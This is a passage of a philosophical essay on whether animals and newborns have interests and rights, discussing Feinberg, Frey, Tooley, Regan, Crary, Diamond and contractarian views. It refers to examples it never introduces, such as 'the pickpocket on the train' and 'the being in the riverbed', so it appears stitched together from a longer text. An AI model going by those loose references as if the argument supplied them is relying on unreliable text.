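Even if a creature has interests, it is a further question whether anyone ought to take them into account. Feinberg thinks many of the higher animals have appetites and rudimentary purposes, and that this makes them able to have rights. But he adds that a person could consistently treat them as pests and deny that they have rights. To conclude that they do, we also need the moral judgement that we should treat them humanely for their own sake, which he thinks most people make. When someone leaves money for the care of her dog, she expects the trustee to look out for the dog's interests, not merely to keep it in good repair as a custodian does the Taj Mahal. This is surely right about the dog, but our reason for believing it doesn't come from a theory of concepts.

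### Frey on language and desire

If interests depend on desires and desires on concepts, one can also argue that animals have no interests, as the American philosopher R. G. Frey did in *Interests and Rights* (1980). His example is a book collector who wants a Gutenberg Bible because he believes that his collection lacks one. According to Frey, this is the belief that the sentence "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" is true. A dog has no language, so it cannot believe that any sentence is true. Frey concludes that it has no beliefs, and therefore no desires or interests.

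Tom Regan, an American philosopher who defended animal rights, replied that children could not learn a language without already having beliefs. A mother who holds up a ball and says "ball" relies on her son to notice the ball and take it to be what she means. Frey's account also seems to lead to a regress. If believing something always means believing that a sentence is true, then the collector must also believe that a second sentence, saying that the first is true, is itself true, and so on without end.

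In *Minding What Already Matters*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2010) makes a similar point against Michael Leahy, who argued that pain has no meaning for animals because they have no language. Leahy observes that a dog licking its wounds can't ask itself how long they will take to heal. Crary answers that children learn language gradually and must already have some of the abilities it draws on. Animals may have those abilities too. If a dog hit by a car lies shaking and whimpering, Leahy has given us no reason to deny that the pain is horrible for it.

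Frey never denied that animals suffer. *R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering* (2008) quotes a passage in which he insists that they are conscious and says he doesn't deny that factory farming makes them suffer. He adds that they lack the reflective awareness that lets people see their experiences as their own. But once he admits that they suffer, his denial that they have interests matters less than it seems to. If a dog is in agony, we have a reason to help it whether or not we say it has an interest in being helped, so either its agony gives it an interest or things other than interests count morally.

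### Tooley's kitten

Tooley argues that the rights a creature can have depend on its concepts. He thinks that a right protects something its owner is able to want. If I ask you to smash my vase, for instance, you don't violate my right to it by smashing it. He also thinks that to want something is to want a proposition to be true. Someone who wants an apple wants it to be true that she will soon be eating one. To want this, she must understand the proposition, which requires having the concepts it contains. So a creature can want to go on existing as a subject of experiences only if it has the concept of such a subject and believes that it is one. Tooley concludes that only creatures that meet these conditions have a serious right to life.

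People don't want anything while they are asleep, and people in a deep depression may want to die. Tooley allows that killing them would violate their right to life, because they have the concepts needed to want to live. Newborn babies lack those concepts, so he accepts that it is permissible to kill a baby within, say, a week of its birth. He is more troubled by adult animals. He thinks a creature can have concepts without language, so an adult cat might have the concept of itself as a continuing subject. If it does, he says, our ordinary treatment of animals may amount to murder.

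He also thinks it is seriously wrong to torture a newborn kitten for an hour but not seriously wrong to kill one. He thinks his theory explains the difference, because the kitten can't want itself to go on existing but, if it has the relevant "phenomenal concepts", it can want a sensation to stop.

This condition is hard to accept. Suppose psychologists discovered that newborn kittens have no concepts. They feel pain and squirm, but they can't class one sensation with another, rightly or wrongly. Tooley would have to say that such a kitten can't want its pain to stop and therefore has no right not to be tortured. But surely the discovery wouldn't give anyone a reason to be less gentle with kittens. Tooley could reply that being in pain includes wanting it to stop, but that would mean some desires don't require concepts, which he denies.

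Babies raise the same difficulty for Feinberg. He thinks that in their first hours they may lack even the rudimentary beliefs that interests require, but he allows that their capacity to feel pain may be enough to give them an interest and a right. If it is, some interests do not consist of desires and aims, and a creature can have them without concepts.

Rodger, Blackshaw and Miller (2018), in *Beyond Infanticide*, object that theories like Tooley's permit considerably worse things than killing infants. Suppose a surgeon painlessly blinds a newborn baby. The baby can't want to be able to see next year, so on Tooley's account the surgeon seems to violate none of its rights. Tooley might say that the surgeon wrongs the older child, who will want to see. Similarly, he thinks a child who inherits an estate has no right to it until she is mature. But if the surgeon kills the baby two days later,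 there will never be an older child, and most people would still think it was wrong to blind the baby.

Even if a creature can have some interests without concepts, concepts may still affect which interests it has. *Animal rights and animal experiments* argues that animals have a right not to be killed or made to suffer in experiments, but no right not to be used in them, because animals lack the fundamental interest in liberty that most people have. By contrast, *Utilitarianism and the Harm of Killing* explains that some utilitarians, including Singer, have thought that the principle of equal consideration for similar interests applies very differently to killing animals than to making them suffer.

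A creature need not have a separate concept for each of its interests. Regan distinguished what a creature is interested in from what is in its interest. A puppy may be interested in its dinner but not in its vaccination, since it has no idea what distemper is, yet both are in its interest. Regan thought that any creature with beliefs, desires, memories and a welfare of its own is the "subject of a life". Warren (1987), in *A Critique of Regan's Animal Rights Theory*, explains that Regan gave all such creatures equal inherent value and inferred that we have a direct duty not to harm them. Having beliefs presumably requires concepts, but Regan offered his criterion as sufficient for inherent value and left open whether simpler creatures might have it too.

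### Crary's objection to lists of capacities

Singer and Regan disagree about which capacities matter, but both assume that we should treat a creature according to its own capacities. Crary calls this assumption moral individualism and thinks it is false of human beings as well as animals. Moral individualism implies that, other things being equal, a person with advanced Alzheimer's disease deserves less consideration than before he fell ill. Most of us think almost the opposite, and regard anyone who takes advantage of such a patient as particularly vile.

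A moral individualist could answer that the patient can still be frightened and confused, and that cheating him is vile because he is so helpless. This answer doesn't work for an example Crary takes from Cora Diamond. A child makes fun of a man with an intellectual disability, in ways the man doesn't understand. His parents find out and are especially outraged, although the man never felt hurt.

Feinberg explains how a person can be injured without knowing it. If somebody spreads lies about me in a distant part of the country, I am injured because I have an interest in my good name. But the man in Diamond's example may have no concept of a reputation or of ridicule, and on Feinberg's account he would then have no interest in protecting his reputation or avoiding ridicule. If the parents are right that their child has wronged him, people can be wronged in ways they have no concepts for.

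The parents might be worried only about their child's character. Kant similarly argued that cruelty to animals is wrong because it makes people crueller to one another. In reply, Crary repeats Mary Midgley's example of a shepherd who treats people better when he can take his temper out on his dogs. Kant's explanation apparently implies that he should go on doing it. But few parents would approve of their child mocking the man, even if it made him kinder to his classmates.

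Crary also argues that we can't recognise what is going on in someone's mind without already having an ethical attitude towards them. We learn what pain is partly because others respond to our cries and teach us to respond to theirs, so hearing a sound as a groan already means hearing it as calling for a response. If she is right, the tempting argument is in the wrong order, because we don't first establish that a creature has certain mental capacities and then ask whether the creature matters morally.

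This is plausible as an account of how children learn about pain, but less so as an account of what adults must continue to feel. The pickpocket on the train can tell that the woman is tired, but he probably hears her sighs only as a chance to steal from her. Crary can reply that she uses "ethical" very broadly, for any sense of what matters in a life, and that people with this sense may still treat one another badly. The pickpocket does have this sense, since he knows that rest matters to the woman. But a sense that even he can have is too weak to show that her tiredness gives him a reason to help her.

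Diamond's example is convincing without this further argument, but deciding what should replace the list of capacities is harder. Ewin and Tapper suggest asking why we distinguish people from other things at all, and answer that human beings depend on social ties. They conclude that someone who has permanently lost consciousness, and with it all capacity for social life, is dead even if a ventilator keeps his heart beating. So their answer also seems to depend on a capacity, though one that the man in Diamond's example has.

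### Creatures that cannot keep a bargain

Someone might think that a creature's interests count morally only if it can take part in morality, whether or not those interests depend on concepts. Feinberg mentions the legal scholar John Chipman Gray, who thought that animals can have neither rights nor duties because they are not moral agents. The usual reply is that babies are not moral agents either, and the law gives them rights that other people can claim for them.

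Some philosophers accept a similar conclusion about babies because they think of morality as a contract that people agree to for their mutual benefit. Regan, who rejected this view, describes it in an essay in Animals Voice's *Animal Nations*. On this view, young children can't sign the contract, so we have no duties to them. We have duties that involve them, but we owe these to the people who love them, usually their parents. Popular animals get some protection in the same way. An orphan whom nobody loved would presumably get no more protection than an unpopular animal.

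The hired killer can understand a contract, and might sign one without meaning to keep it. Most people would say that he has forfeited his liberty by his crimes, but few would say that he has also forfeited his claim not to be burned for fun, even though he has never had any moral concern. Having interests that count therefore doesn't require moral concern. If the kitten's pain is enough to give it such interests, having them doesn't clearly require concepts either. The being in the riverbed, meanwhile, may have concepts without having any interests.

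The killer's concepts do give the guard more ways to hurt him. If the guard threatens to burn him with cigarettes again tomorrow, the killer will lie awake thinking about it. A dog in the next cell wouldn't understand the threat and would sleep through the night, but the guard would still have a good reason not to burn it.
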